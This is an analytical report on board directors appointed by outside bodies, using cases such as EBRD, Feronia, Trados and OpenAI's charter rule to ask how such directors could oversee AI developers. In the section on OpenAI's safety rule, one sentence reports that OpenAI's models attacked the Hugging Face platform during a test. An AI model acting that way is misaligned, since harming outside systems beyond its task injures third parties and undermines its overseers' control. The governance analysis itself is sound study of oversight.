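EBRD accepted most of the evaluators' criticism. In March 2021 it asked a senior banker to set up a central office for nominee directors, with clearer objectives, proper assessments and a better database. It also planned to recruit more outsiders and women. EBRD warned that how far it carried out these plans would depend on the money available.

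### What made a director influential

The table groups the 14 cases by the evaluators' rating of how much influence EBRD's representative had. In two cases the bank had only a non-voting observer. The returns are yearly rates, and EBRD had not yet sold its shares in some of the companies.

| Rated influence | Cases | EBRD's position | Governance action plan | Yearly return, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
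| High | 5 | Director | Four had one; the fifth was a regulated bank | 4.5% to 18.3% |
| Medium | 4 | Director | Three had one; the fourth was a regulated bank | 5% and 206% |
| Low | 3 | Director | None | −47% and 2.4% |
| None | 2 | Observer | One had one | 4.1% |

Written plans seem to have mattered. Four investments failed to produce the expected returns or reforms. According to the review's summary, three of them either had no value creation and governance plans or had plans that the bank had left out of the shareholder agreement, the contract that sets out the owners' rights. According to the more detailed chapter, these three had no plans at all. Either way, the directors had no agreed list of changes to hold the company to.

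The fourth was a Turkish manufacturer in which EBRD owned 15%. It had a governance plan, but EBRD had only an observer on the board, and the company met none of its ten governance targets. Observers can sometimes be useful, however. At a telecoms company in eastern Europe with only one other shareholder, who had full control, an observer kept the bank informed and gave financial advice. Becker and colleagues thought a full director would have added nothing there.

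A good relationship with the main owner mattered at least as much as a plan. The founder of a regional farming group, which had no supervisory board before the investment, asked for two EBRD directors because he wanted the bank's advice. One of the directors helped write the governance plan, and the founder trusted EBRD's representative enough to discuss who would eventually succeed him. At a bank in the Caucasus, the first nominee, an outsider, did not get on well with the client. EBRD replaced the nominee with an experienced staff member, who built a better relationship and dealt with the central bank over the founder's role in the business.

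Expertise did not give directors much influence when the owners wanted something else. At a company listed on London's junior stock market, EBRD appointed a technical expert who could make no progress, and the bank later sold its shares at a loss. At a stock exchange under state control, the state-owned shareholders installed a new chief executive without consulting EBRD. The nominee resigned and the bank sold its shares. All three directors with low influence came from outside EBRD, but this is weak evidence about outsiders in general, because the companies' dispersed, divided or state-controlled ownership would have made the job hard for anyone.

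Half of the directors surveyed had sat on a board committee, and 14 of 55 had chaired one. The evaluators took this as a sign that many were active, though a director can chair a committee without changing much.

The EBRD case that came closest to a confrontation involved a chain of petrol stations in eastern Europe. The director pointed out serious problems and pressed the managers for revised plans, apparently with some success, but he also thought the managers were the best team in the country. An AI developer's outside director matters most when managers are determined to go ahead despite the director's objections, and EBRD's cases contain very little evidence about that situation.

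The review also did not compare companies that had an EBRD director with similar companies that had none, so the successful ones might have done just as well without the director. A founder who wants to improve the company will probably both sign an action plan and listen to the nominee, which would make plans look more effective than they are. The influence ratings rely heavily on interviews with the directors and the bankers who managed them. EBRD warned that the sample was too small to prove that plans improve returns.

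Returns are also a poor measure of a director's performance. Two directors with high influence sat on the boards of companies that returned 4.7% and 4.5% a year, hardly more than the 4.1% from the Turkish company with only an observer. The investment that returned 206% had three EBRD directors, but a private equity fund was in charge. And returns don't measure whether a director prevented an accident.

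An earlier consultancy project for EBRD has a similar weakness, because all its respondents were judging their own boards. The firm, Compass, surveyed 117 nominees and 38 board chairs and found that companies with better board practices also performed better financially.

### A board seat at Feronia

At Feronia, a palm oil company in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a development bank had a board seat, a plan and a good deal of information. CDC Group, the British government's development finance institution, invested in the company in 2013. Marketwire (2013) reported that Keith Alexander joined Feronia's board as CDC's nominee and became chair of a new committee on environmental, social and governance matters. CDC could appoint a second director. Development banks from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands later lent to the company.

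Six years later, Human Rights Watch's *A Dirty Investment* (2019) described serious harm on Feronia's three plantations. Its researchers visited all three and interviewed more than 200 people. They found that over 200 workers mixed or sprayed pesticides without adequate protection. Many reported eye and skin problems or impotence, although the researchers could not prove that pesticides were the cause. At least two of the company's three mills dumped untreated waste, and villagers downstream of one said it had polluted their only source of drinking water. Several day labourers said they earned about $1.20 a day.

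All four banks admitted to Human Rights Watch that they knew about waste dumping and problems with protective equipment at Feronia. The company reported every quarter to the board's environmental and social committee, which the banks attended as observers. The banks also visited at least once a year and received an annual report from a consultant.

Feronia had the kind of binding plan that the EBRD review recommends. A summary of the plan listed the provision of protective equipment as complete, although many workers still lacked it. The summary also contained no specific measures to protect water sources. A plan like this can make oversight worse, because a director who sees an item marked complete has less reason to ask about it again.

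In a joint reply published by the Dutch development bank FMO (2019), the lenders said that they had rescued a company whose previous owner had effectively abandoned it. They said that wages had more than doubled since 2013, protective equipment had become mandatory, and the company had drilled or repaired 72 wells. They also disputed the account of wages, saying that the average worker earned $3.30 a day. CDC Group (2015) had earlier argued that Feronia would have failed without its money, and that 3,500 jobs would have been lost along with the schools and hospitals that the company ran.

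The lenders also said the waste was organic and did not threaten human health, so they had let the dumping continue for a limited time and put medical care, education and housing first. That choice may have been defensible for a very poor region, but the assurance about health is hard to accept because Feronia tested the waste at its two largest plantations for only one of nine measures in the World Bank Group's guidelines. The lenders promised better water monitoring only after Human Rights Watch published its findings.

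CDC could not dictate the company's decisions. Human Rights Watch put CDC's stake at about 38%, while another investor, Straight KKM 2, held almost 42% after May 2019, according to GlobeNewswire's *CDC Group plc and Straight KKM 2 Limited Acquire Common Shares* (2019). Without the board's minutes, outsiders cannot judge the performance of CDC's nominee, because they cannot tell whether he demanded faster changes and lost the argument or agreed that the changes could wait.

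The lenders' own account shows that they tolerated a known problem because they had other priorities. They could have threatened to withhold money, but Feronia might then have collapsed, and they would have lost both their investment and the improvements they had paid for. *CDC* (Duddridge, 2020), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, put CDC's total investment in Feronia at $76.6 million, by which time the company was in restructuring.

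The lenders announced 14 measures in response to the findings. Human Rights Watch later told a British parliamentary committee that CDC had not at that time committed to fixing the weaknesses in its own oversight.

### What an AI appointer would need

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no money in Anthropic, so it does not face the conflict that CDC faced at Feronia, but it still needs most of what EBRD lacked. IFC has a permanent search office to prevent problems like the trust's empty seat in 2026. Such an office would be expensive for four seats, but the trust could share one with other appointers.

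Finding candidates would be harder for an AI developer than for a food company. IFC looks mainly for people with experience of boards, finance and developing countries, and there are many of them. Far fewer people can judge whether a test of a model's dangerous abilities was sound, and many of those work for an AI developer or own shares in one. An appointer might have to train experienced directors in AI safety, or researchers in board work, well before a seat falls vacant, and either would take longer than EBRD's two days of training.

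The director would also need written objectives, and Feronia shows how to word them. One objective could be that no model goes on sale until an outside laboratory has tested the final version and the director has read its findings. This would be better than "Adopt a testing policy", which a company can meet without becoming any safer. The appointer should put the objective in its agreement with the company, so that the director can cite the company's promise and not just a personal opinion. The director would still have to judge each case, because an objective may not fit models that the company builds later.

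The appointer should pay the director, and the pay should not depend on the company's share price. It should also cover far more time than most board jobs require. If a month a year is normal for a manufacturer or a local bank, the director of a company that releases several powerful models a year might need two or three months, along with at least one technical assistant who works for the director and not for the company. Even EBRD's directors needed help from the bank, whose compliance office received 14 requests in one quarter of 2020 for advice about conflicts of interest, confidentiality and similar matters.

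A ban of perhaps two years on later jobs with the company would also be sensible. One of EBRD's senior managers sat on the board of a ports company as the bank's nominee, left the bank and then became an independent director of the same company. The evaluators questioned how fair this looked. A director who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be agreeable, and AI developers can offer much more money than a ports company.

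Finally, the appointer would have to keep a record of what each director asked for, what they received, when they objected and how the company responded. It would need this record to judge directors because it cannot count the accidents they prevented. If a director approves ten releases without asking for an extra test, the appointer should at least find out why. Much of the record would have to stay confidential, but an outside reviewer could read it every few years, and the appointer could consult it before reappointing a director.

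## Whose interests the director must serve

Under most company laws, directors must serve the company as a whole, not the shareholders who helped elect them (Nestor 2018, *Board Effectiveness in International Financial Institutions*). A director must therefore side with the company when its interests conflict with the appointer's. The company's legal form determines how much this duty restricts a director whom a government appoints to protect the public. OpenAI has adopted a rule that reverses the usual duty for one kind of decision.

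### Nominee directors in British law

Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires each director to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. The director must have regard to the company's effect on the community and the environment, but the shareholders' benefit remains the goal. Section 173 requires independent judgment, so a director cannot simply carry out an appointer's instructions. Under section 175, a director must avoid conflicts between the company's interests and their own interests or other duties, unless the company properly authorises the conflict.

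Section 172 also makes an exception for companies with purposes other than their shareholders' benefit, whose directors must pursue those purposes too. The founders of an AI developer could write public safety into its constitution, and a nominee who voted for safety would then be serving the company.

British judges had dealt with nominee directors long before the Act. In *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1959), the society had set up a rayon company with two outsiders and chosen three of its five directors. When the society no longer needed the company, the society deprived it of material, and the three directors did nothing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made the society buy out the two minority shareholders at a fair price. Lord Denning, one of the judges, thought the three directors had wrongly put the society first by doing nothing. A director whom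 a cloud provider appointed to an AI developer's board would be in a similar position if they kept quiet while the provider cut off the developer's computing power.

*Kuwait Asia Bank* (1991), an appeal from New Zealand, concerned two bank employees who sat on the board of a failed deposit-taking company. The judges held that the bank was not responsible for its employees' carelessness as directors, because in that role they had to ignore the bank's wishes. The ruling suggests that a government could appoint a director without being liable for the director's mistakes, but giving the director orders would put that protection at risk.

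In *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), a dispute between the owners of a Welsh rugby club, the Court of Appeal said that directors do not owe a duty to the person who nominated them merely because of the nomination. They may still take that person's interests into account, provided they honestly believe that their decision is best for the company. A government's nominee in Britain could therefore raise the government's worries about a model, but would have to explain why those worries should matter to the company.

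### The sale of Trados

Delaware applies the same principle, as a case about Trados, a maker of translation software, shows. Venture capital firms bought preferred shares in Trados from 2000 onwards and placed directors on its board. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. The preferred shareholders had a right to the first $57.9 million of any sale, but the board had also promised the managers a bonus if the company was sold. The managers received $7.8 million and the preferred shareholders $52.2 million. The ordinary shareholders received nothing, and one of them sued.

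*In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013) uses an example from two law professors to explain the conflict. In the example, preferred shareholders have a right to the first $50 million of a startup's value. In a year the startup will be worth either $90 million or nothing, with equal probability, and a buyer offers $45 million today.

| | Preferred shareholders | Ordinary shareholders | Total |
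|---|---|---|---|
| Sell today | $45 million | $0 | $45 million |
| Wait a year (expected value) | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million |

Selling and waiting are worth the same overall, but the preferred shareholders would much rather sell and the ordinary shareholders would much rather wait. A director who also works for a preferred shareholder cannot satisfy both groups.

Laster found that six of the seven directors had a conflict. Two were managers who gained personally from the sale. Three others worked for the venture capital firms and owed duties to them as well as to Trados. In Delaware, the way a director reaches the board does not change whom the director must serve. Laster rejected some scholars' argument that directors elected by preferred shareholders could favour those shareholders.

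A Delaware court normally leaves a board's decision alone if it had some rational basis. Because most of Trados's directors had conflicts of interest, they instead had to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The process was unfair, and Laster called the evidence at trial "replete with contradictions". The directors still won because he concluded that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale, so paying nothing for them was fair. Unpaid dividends kept adding to what the preferred shareholders could claim, and Trados's business plan would have left nothing for the ordinary shareholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (Berger, 2013) reported that the directors had not breached their duties. Berger's firm had represented them.

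The case is of limited help in dealing with a conflicted board at an AI developer. The stricter test applies when a board lacks a majority of independent and disinterested directors, so one government official on a board of seven would not normally trigger it. And while a judge can estimate years later what shares were worth, they have no similar way to decide how much risk to the public was fair.

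### A profitable release that endangers the public

The release in the earlier example would earn a developer worth $50 billion another $1 billion but could cause $500 billion of damage. It is a good bet for shareholders if the chance of an accident is below 2%, but if everyone's losses count, the chance must be below 0.2%. A government nominee on the board who thinks the chance is 1% would therefore see the release as a good bet for shareholders but a bad one for society as a whole.

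In an ordinary Delaware company, the director can ask for more tests, propose a delay and question the managers' estimates. She can also look for costs to the company the managers have left out, such as lost customers or stricter regulation after a smaller accident. If a new test persuades her that the chance of the larger accident is really 3%, she can oppose the release on the basis of shareholders' interests alone. These estimates are so uncertain that a cautious director will often be able to make such an argument honestly.

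But the director cannot safely tell the board that she opposes the release for the public's sake even though it is good for shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a comparable example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). He says Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that refusing it would have breached their duties.

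Her position is much stronger if the release would break a law, because Delaware does not let directors break the law for profit. A statute requiring an outside test before any release would therefore help her more than a general instruction to think about the public. She would only have to persuade her colleagues that the company had skipped the test, not that the public's interests matter more than profit.

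If she loses the vote six to one, nobody has much reason to sue her, since her vote changed nothing. If she casts the deciding vote against the release, shareholders might sue on the company's behalf and argue that she was really serving the government. They would have a better case if she were a serving official with duties to a ministry, like the directors who worked for Trados's investors. People injured in an accident could sue the company for the harm, but they could not sue her for disloyalty, because she owed her loyalty to the company. The government could replace her, but it could not sue her merely because it had appointed her. Separate confidentiality rules determine whether she may even tell the government about the release.

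In a public benefit corporation, an externally appointed director can say openly that $5 billion of expected damage to the public outweighs the profit and vote no, but a colleague can weigh the same facts differently and vote yes. As The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* points out, the board decides how to weigh the interests. Delaware law protects that decision if the directors are informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person would have made it.

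Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. When Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* why it had set up its trust, it said that the public benefit form allows directors to balance these interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. Even the trust would probably fall short of the threshold, because it owns only one share. Unless its private agreement with Anthropic gives it another way to sue, it has to replace directors who strike the wrong balance rather than take them to court.

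### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

The attorneys general obtained a stricter rule from OpenAI in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's charter to include it. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. The rule also covers members of the nonprofit parent's safety committee.

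Anthropic says that in every decision its directors have to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The table applies each rule to the release with a 1% chance of an accident.

| | Ordinary Delaware company | Anthropic | OpenAI, on safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
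| What directors weigh | Shareholders' interests | Shareholders, people affected and the stated public benefit | The mission only |
| The example release | Approve, unless the company faces further costs | Directors may vote either way | Refuse, unless the benefit to humanity exceeds $5 billion |
| Who can go to court | Shareholders | Shareholders above the threshold | Also the attorneys general |

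OpenAI's rule is clearly better for a cautious director deciding on a release. She no longer has to argue that a danger to the public would also hurt the company, and a colleague cannot answer her by pointing to the $1 billion.

That colleague can still count what the model would do for its users, because the mission includes spreading the benefits of AI. He can also argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research or to stay ahead of a less careful rival. He may not count that money as a benefit to shareholders, but he can count it as a means to the mission. However, the rule requires him to explain how the money would help humanity, and the other directors can ask what the company would spend it on.

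Much also depends on which decisions count as "safety and security". The attorneys general include everything the safety committee decides, according to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring. The group later noted, though, in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), that OpenAI had not published its own interpretation. A vote on releasing a model with dangerous abilities surely counts, but a vote to borrow $50 billion for data centres might not, even though the debt would make every later delay more expensive. Anthropic's weaker duty has the advantage of covering the borrowing too.

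Directors also make only a few of the decisions that affect safety, and a rule about what they may consider cannot help with decisions that never reach them. Not For Private Gain recounts that before OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, staff had linked suspicious activity to a test that was under way but advised that stopping it "was not required". The group could not establish whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier problems.

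The public officials who negotiated the rule can also try to enforce it. The California Attorney General can take a dispute about the agreement to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". The attorneys general would still need to learn how the directors reached a decision, and a board that cared mainly about profit would be unlikely to record that motive in its minutes.

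Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards have two sets of duties. The California agreement requires them to take yearly training on these duties, so that they serve the mission and not private interests. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It would be better if the nonprofit chose the trainer, because the training is partly about when to overrule the company.

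### How appointers influence decisions

Written duties do not stop directors from favouring the people who appointed them. Sameer Gandhi, who sat on the Trados board for the investment firm Sequoia, reported to his partners in 2003 that the company was "on track" but that Sequoia owned too little of it to earn a meaningful return. At the end of the year, he thought that Trados should be able to grow by 50% in 2004, but that Sequoia could hope to recover only part of its money. Early in 2004, after record revenue, he asked an investment banker to approach the chief executive and begin preparing for a sale. Gandhi may have believed that a sale was best for everyone, but his reports show that he was judging Trados partly by what Sequoia could get out of it.

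In *Financial Expertise of Directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) looked for this kind of influence on a larger scale, at nearly 300 large US companies from the late 1980s to 2001. When commercial bankers joined a board, the company borrowed more. The extra money went mostly to companies with good credit but poor investment opportunities, which are safe customers for a bank but have little use for a loan. Companies with investment bankers on the board issued larger bonds and made worse acquisitions, and bankers earn fees from both kinds of deal.

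The study doesn't prove that the bankers caused all of this, since a company that plans to borrow may invite a banker to join its board. These companies also generally chose the bankers themselves, unlike companies with externally appointed directors. But the pattern matches what the bankers' employers would want, and an employer that picks the director would probably have at least as much influence. If a cloud provider appointed a director to an AI developer's board, that director might similarly favour larger models and more computing power, and sincerely regard both as good for the developer.

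OpenAI's recent appointments raise a related concern. In 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both of its boards. Each runs a company that uses OpenAI's products, and OpenAI profiles those companies on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. A customer might want a new model early, or might want it to be especially safe, so it's hard to predict how this would affect their decisions. The California agreement requires a majority of the company's board to be independent, but it lets that board decide who is independent.

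A director appointed by an organization with a public aim can also have a conflict of interest. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable grant-maker, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. According to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Org Chart*, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders, including the two Amodeis, left OpenAI in 2020. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021.

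By the end of his term, one of OpenAI's directors had a close family tie to the founders of a competitor. Nothing suggests that he misused his position, and his appointer had not changed its views on safety. An appointer has to check its directors' interests every year, not only when it chooses them, because people in this small field often change companies, marry each other or start new firms.

Jay Kreps's departure from Anthropic's board is harder to interpret. Kreps ran Confluent, a data software company, and Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* stressed his experience in building technology companies and his knowledge of data systems. Palazzolo still listed him as a director on 18 May 2026, four days before he left. No public explanation is known. He may have had a conflict of interest, disagreed with his colleagues or lacked time for the role, and these reasons would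 mean very different things for the trust.

Since its listing, Anthropic has had to tell investors if a director resigns over a disagreement with the company. The trust could go further and publish a short reason whenever one of its directors leaves. Directors might then be less frank in their resignation letters, but a sentence saying whether the director left over a policy dispute or for a new job would not reveal much.

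### Serving two masters

A common objection to externally appointed directors is that someone who serves two masters serves neither well. Nestor saw this problem while advising the boards of international lenders and serving on one of them, the board of the European Investment Bank. Most directors of these institutions are civil servants appointed by member governments. They have a legal duty to serve their own country, but the institution expects them to put the institution's interests first. Nestor calls the tension "almost schizophrenic". It is worst when a director is the only one opposing something that matters to their country, or has confidential papers that their government would like to see. He thinks these boards spend much of their time negotiating between governments and too little supervising the institution.

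This is an experienced adviser's judgment rather than a measurement, and it concerns boards on which almost every director represents a government. One public nominee among seven directors would not turn each meeting into a negotiation, but would often be in the minority of one that Nestor describes.

Companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in Denmark, provide some evidence against the objection. Their boards have to run a business while answering to an owner with no private shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that most studies find these companies perform about as well financially as comparable ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. Less research has examined their benefit to society, but it suggests that they do at least as well there too. Founders who give a company to a foundation may have built unusually solid businesses, so foundation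 ownership may not fully explain these results. Still, they suggest that a board can serve both a business and a purpose when the owner does not need a quick profit.

IFC, the World Bank Group's private investment arm, manages the problem with rules for its own employees, which it describes in *Facilitating Multiple Roles* (2018). If an employee joins a company's board while overseeing IFC's investment in a competitor, IFC gives the work on the competitor to someone else, cuts the employee off from it, and tells the company about the conflict. When the board discusses something that involves IFC's own interests, the employee must not receive the papers, join the discussion or vote.

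IFC considers some conflicts too serious to manage in this way. If it owns shares in a company and has also brought in other lenders, it may nominate an outsider to the board but not one of its own employees. A government that buys AI systems for its army could likewise choose a safety director from outside the government.

Disclosure takes little effort and should be automatic, but it only warns the other directors. Recusal, which means staying out of a decision because of a conflict, works well for a contract between the company and the appointer. On safety decisions, it would defeat the purpose of the appointment. A government nominee who had to leave the room whenever the public's interests differed from the company's would miss the votes she was appointed to cast. At Anthropic, the trust would also lose its majority if one trust director recused herself, just as it does when a seat is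 empty.

The remedies that lawyers drew from Trados have a similar limit. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Finds Flaws by Board in Sale of VC-Backed Company* mentions a special committee of disinterested directors, an outside fairness opinion, and a vote of shareholders without a conflict of interest. A committee of directors who own no shares in the company could usefully review a release, but a shareholder vote could not, because most of the people at risk are not shareholders.

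A legislature could instead give the nominee a statutory duty to the public. Ireland called the directors it placed on rescued banks "public interest directors" but did not change company law, so the title did not change their legal duties. The US defence industry provides a better precedent. The government approves certain directors of foreign-owned contractors, and they undertake to protect classified information. This public duty is specific, so it is clear when it applies.

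A broad duty to the public would be much harder to apply than a specific one. Laster rejected a proposal that directors should maximise the combined value of preferred and ordinary shares, partly because directors who must satisfy several groups become less accountable. A director who must serve shareholders, users and humanity at once can justify almost any vote by saying it serves one of them. A duty to oppose any release that has not passed an outside safety test would give the director fewer excuses.

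If the nominee were the only director with such a duty, the others might treat her as an opponent and make decisions before she arrived at meetings. OpenAI's approach is better in this respect because the same rule applies to every director. A law could copy it by requiring all directors of a large AI developer to ignore profit when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. This would be worse for shareholders, but they would know about the rule when they invested.

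A director who relies on such a rule should also have an indemnity, a promise to cover legal costs and any damages. The Trados directors won, but only eight years after the sale, following a five-day trial with more than 650 exhibits. The shareholder's lawyers questioned two of them about their personal wealth. Delaware lets a company protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, which is what shareholders would probably allege against a government's nominee. The appointer should therefore sign a contract to pay for her defence. The contract should continue after she leaves the board, and the appointer should not be able to cancel it over a vote it dislikes. It should exclude deliberate wrongdoing, such as selling the company's secrets.

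## What an outside director gets to know

Even a director whose duties let her put safety first can act only on what she knows. Managers write the papers she reads before a meeting, choose which staff speak to the board and decide which problems are serious enough to mention. She can miss a danger even if nobody lies to her, because an executive who thinks a test result is unimportant will leave it out, and she will not know to ask for it.

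### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain why an honest chief executive might still withhold information from the board. The board in their model both advises the chief executive and monitors him, which sometimes means overruling him, and it does both better when it knows more. He wants the advice but would rather choose the company's projects himself, so he must weigh better advice against a greater risk of losing control.

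Sharing information with the board increases the risk that it will take over a decision. A board that lacks the facts would probably decide wrongly, so it gains little from intervening. Once it knows the facts, it can expect to choose well, so it tries harder to intervene.

A simplified version of the model needs only four quantities. By sharing what he knows, the chief executive gets advice worth *G* to him. If the board overrules him, he loses *L*. The board does so with probability *p₀* if he keeps the information to himself and *p₁* if he shares it. He shares it when

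*G* > (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *L*

Suppose the advice is worth $3 million to him and he would pay $20 million to avoid losing control of the decision.

| | Friendly board | Tough board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of overruling him if he withholds the information | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of overruling him if he shares it | 15% | 40% |
| Expected cost to him of sharing | $2 million | $6 million |
| His choice | Share | Withhold |
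| Resulting chance that the board overrules him | 15% | 10% |

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a tough board intervenes less often than one that is friendly to management, because the tough board doesn't know what is going on. They conclude that shareholders can be better off with the friendly board.

That conclusion is much less attractive when the aim is to prevent accidents. In the example, the friendly board hears everything but still lets the chief executive have his way 85% of the time. An appointer would do better to keep the tough directors and take away the chief executive's choice about what to share. If he had to share everything, the tough board would overrule him 40% of the time. A penalty for hiding information would have the same effect if he expected it to cost him more than $3 million.

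A director can also learn more by being useful to the chief executive. A chief executive who needs help with regulators or a difficult product approval will probably tell more to a director who can provide it than to one who only objects.

### When outsiders join a board

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested whether information matters this much in practice. Companies normally choose their own directors, so a successful company with many outsiders might have succeeded without them. To avoid this problem, the study examined US companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors. After the outsiders joined, performance improved at companies they could easily learn about and got worse at companies that were hard to learn about.

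The study concerns business performance, so it does not show that outsiders make a company more dangerous. But an AI developer must be one of the harder companies for an outsider to understand. Its test results are difficult to interpret and go out of date when the next model arrives, and the company keeps many details secret from competitors. Adding several distinguished generalists to its board and giving them only the usual papers could easily do more harm than good.

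Managers can, however, make a company easier to learn about by publishing more, keeping better records and explaining things more clearly. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) looked at 1,849 companies around the time that US stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that had to change their boards typically raised the share of independent directors by 18 percentage points. Their investors' information disadvantage, estimated from the gap between buying and selling prices for the shares, then fell by about 6%.

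This finding concerns what investors know, not what managers tell directors in private, so it need not contradict the friendly-boards model. The exception was firms where managers were probably hard to remove, for example because insiders owned a lot of shares. These firms' public forecasts became less precise and somewhat less frequent after the independent directors arrived. The other measures of openness showed no clear difference between these firms and the rest. The founders of Meta and SpaceX hold most of the votes, so an outside director there has particular reason to expect vague answers.

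### Inside eleven Israeli boardrooms

Researchers rarely see what happens at board meetings. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) is based on the board minutes of eleven Israeli companies, nine owned entirely by the state and two about half owned by it. Government ministers appoint the directors of such companies, so the minutes are unusually direct evidence about externally appointed directors. They cover a year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and run to 4,758 pages.

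The boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, only 2.5% of the time. Managers gave them a single option on 99% of the issues. The boards asked for more information on 8% of the issues, with a range from 1% at one company to 21% at another. Most meetings dealt with many issues, so in 63% of meetings the board did at least one thing beyond agreeing, such as asking for an update or changing a proposal.

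A board that almost never votes against management may still be active. Managers may drop a proposal that they expect to lose, and the directors often argued with each other before voting the same way. The minutes also leave out conversations between meetings. But the boards were least likely to disagree on business matters, where they rejected or changed only 1% of proposals, and they asked most of their questions about audits, contracts and staff benefits.

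In their earlier working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) describe a company that had to replace a major strategic partner. The chief executive kept the board informed about the candidates, picked one himself and announced his choice as an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. An AI developer's managers could present a model release in the same way, and an outside director might not realise that the company had made a decision until it was too late to object.

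Two other companies in the study wanted to offer early retirement to a large number of employees. At the first, a director asked about the cost and received a single figure, with no explanation of what it included. The board approved the plan almost at once. The second board received detailed costs and still asked who would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. It approved the plan only at the next meeting, after it got the answers. A director who hears that a new model "passed its safety tests" is in the position of the first board. She needs to ask which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and what result would have counted as a failure.

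The most worrying case involved a young chief executive who was good at starting projects but bad at running the company. The operating figures became so poor that he stopped reporting them to the board. The directors took many months to decide he should go. A list of the reports due at each meeting would have made the missing figures easier to notice.

These directors earned only $185 to $350 per meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on how well they or the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. Whoever appoints a director to an AI developer's board could pay much more, but the director would still need to know what to ask for.

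### What she would need to see

A director at an AI developer would need at least four kinds of information, and people who report to the chief executive produce nearly all of it.

| Information | Who produces it | What a summary may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Safety and research teams, sometimes outside laboratories | Tests that nobody ran, or that used an earlier version of the model |
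| Security incidents | Security engineers, often from computer logs | Early warnings that staff dismissed |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Research and infrastructure teams | Which systems the models can reach, and who checks their work |
| Computing plans | Finance and infrastructure teams | Commitments that would make a later delay unaffordable |

An outside director will probably hear most about computing plans, because managers need the board's approval for large expenses. Internal use of models is the easiest to miss. A public launch at least appears in the news, but a company can let its own staff use a powerful model for months without anything prompting someone to tell the board.

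An outside director needs a short report from someone who has no reason to please the chief executive, and permission to check it against the original records. Raw data alone would not be enough, because a director with no assistants cannot read thousands of pages of test results, and managers who wanted to hide something could bury it there.

### What OpenAI's board did not hear

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, said in a 2024 interview that the directors had learned about the launch on Twitter. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that CEO Sam Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting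 of CEO Sam Altman*. She said he had also not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies.

Several people repeated or added to these claims in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner said she had become used to the board not being informed, Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said Altman had sometimes deceived her and others, although she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Tasha McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

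OpenAI maintains that the launch was not a major event at the time. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, replied to Toner that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project. It used GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months, as Business Insider reported. They also said that they had found Altman highly forthcoming and that a review led by the law firm WilmerHale had already examined the old board's complaints thoroughly. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

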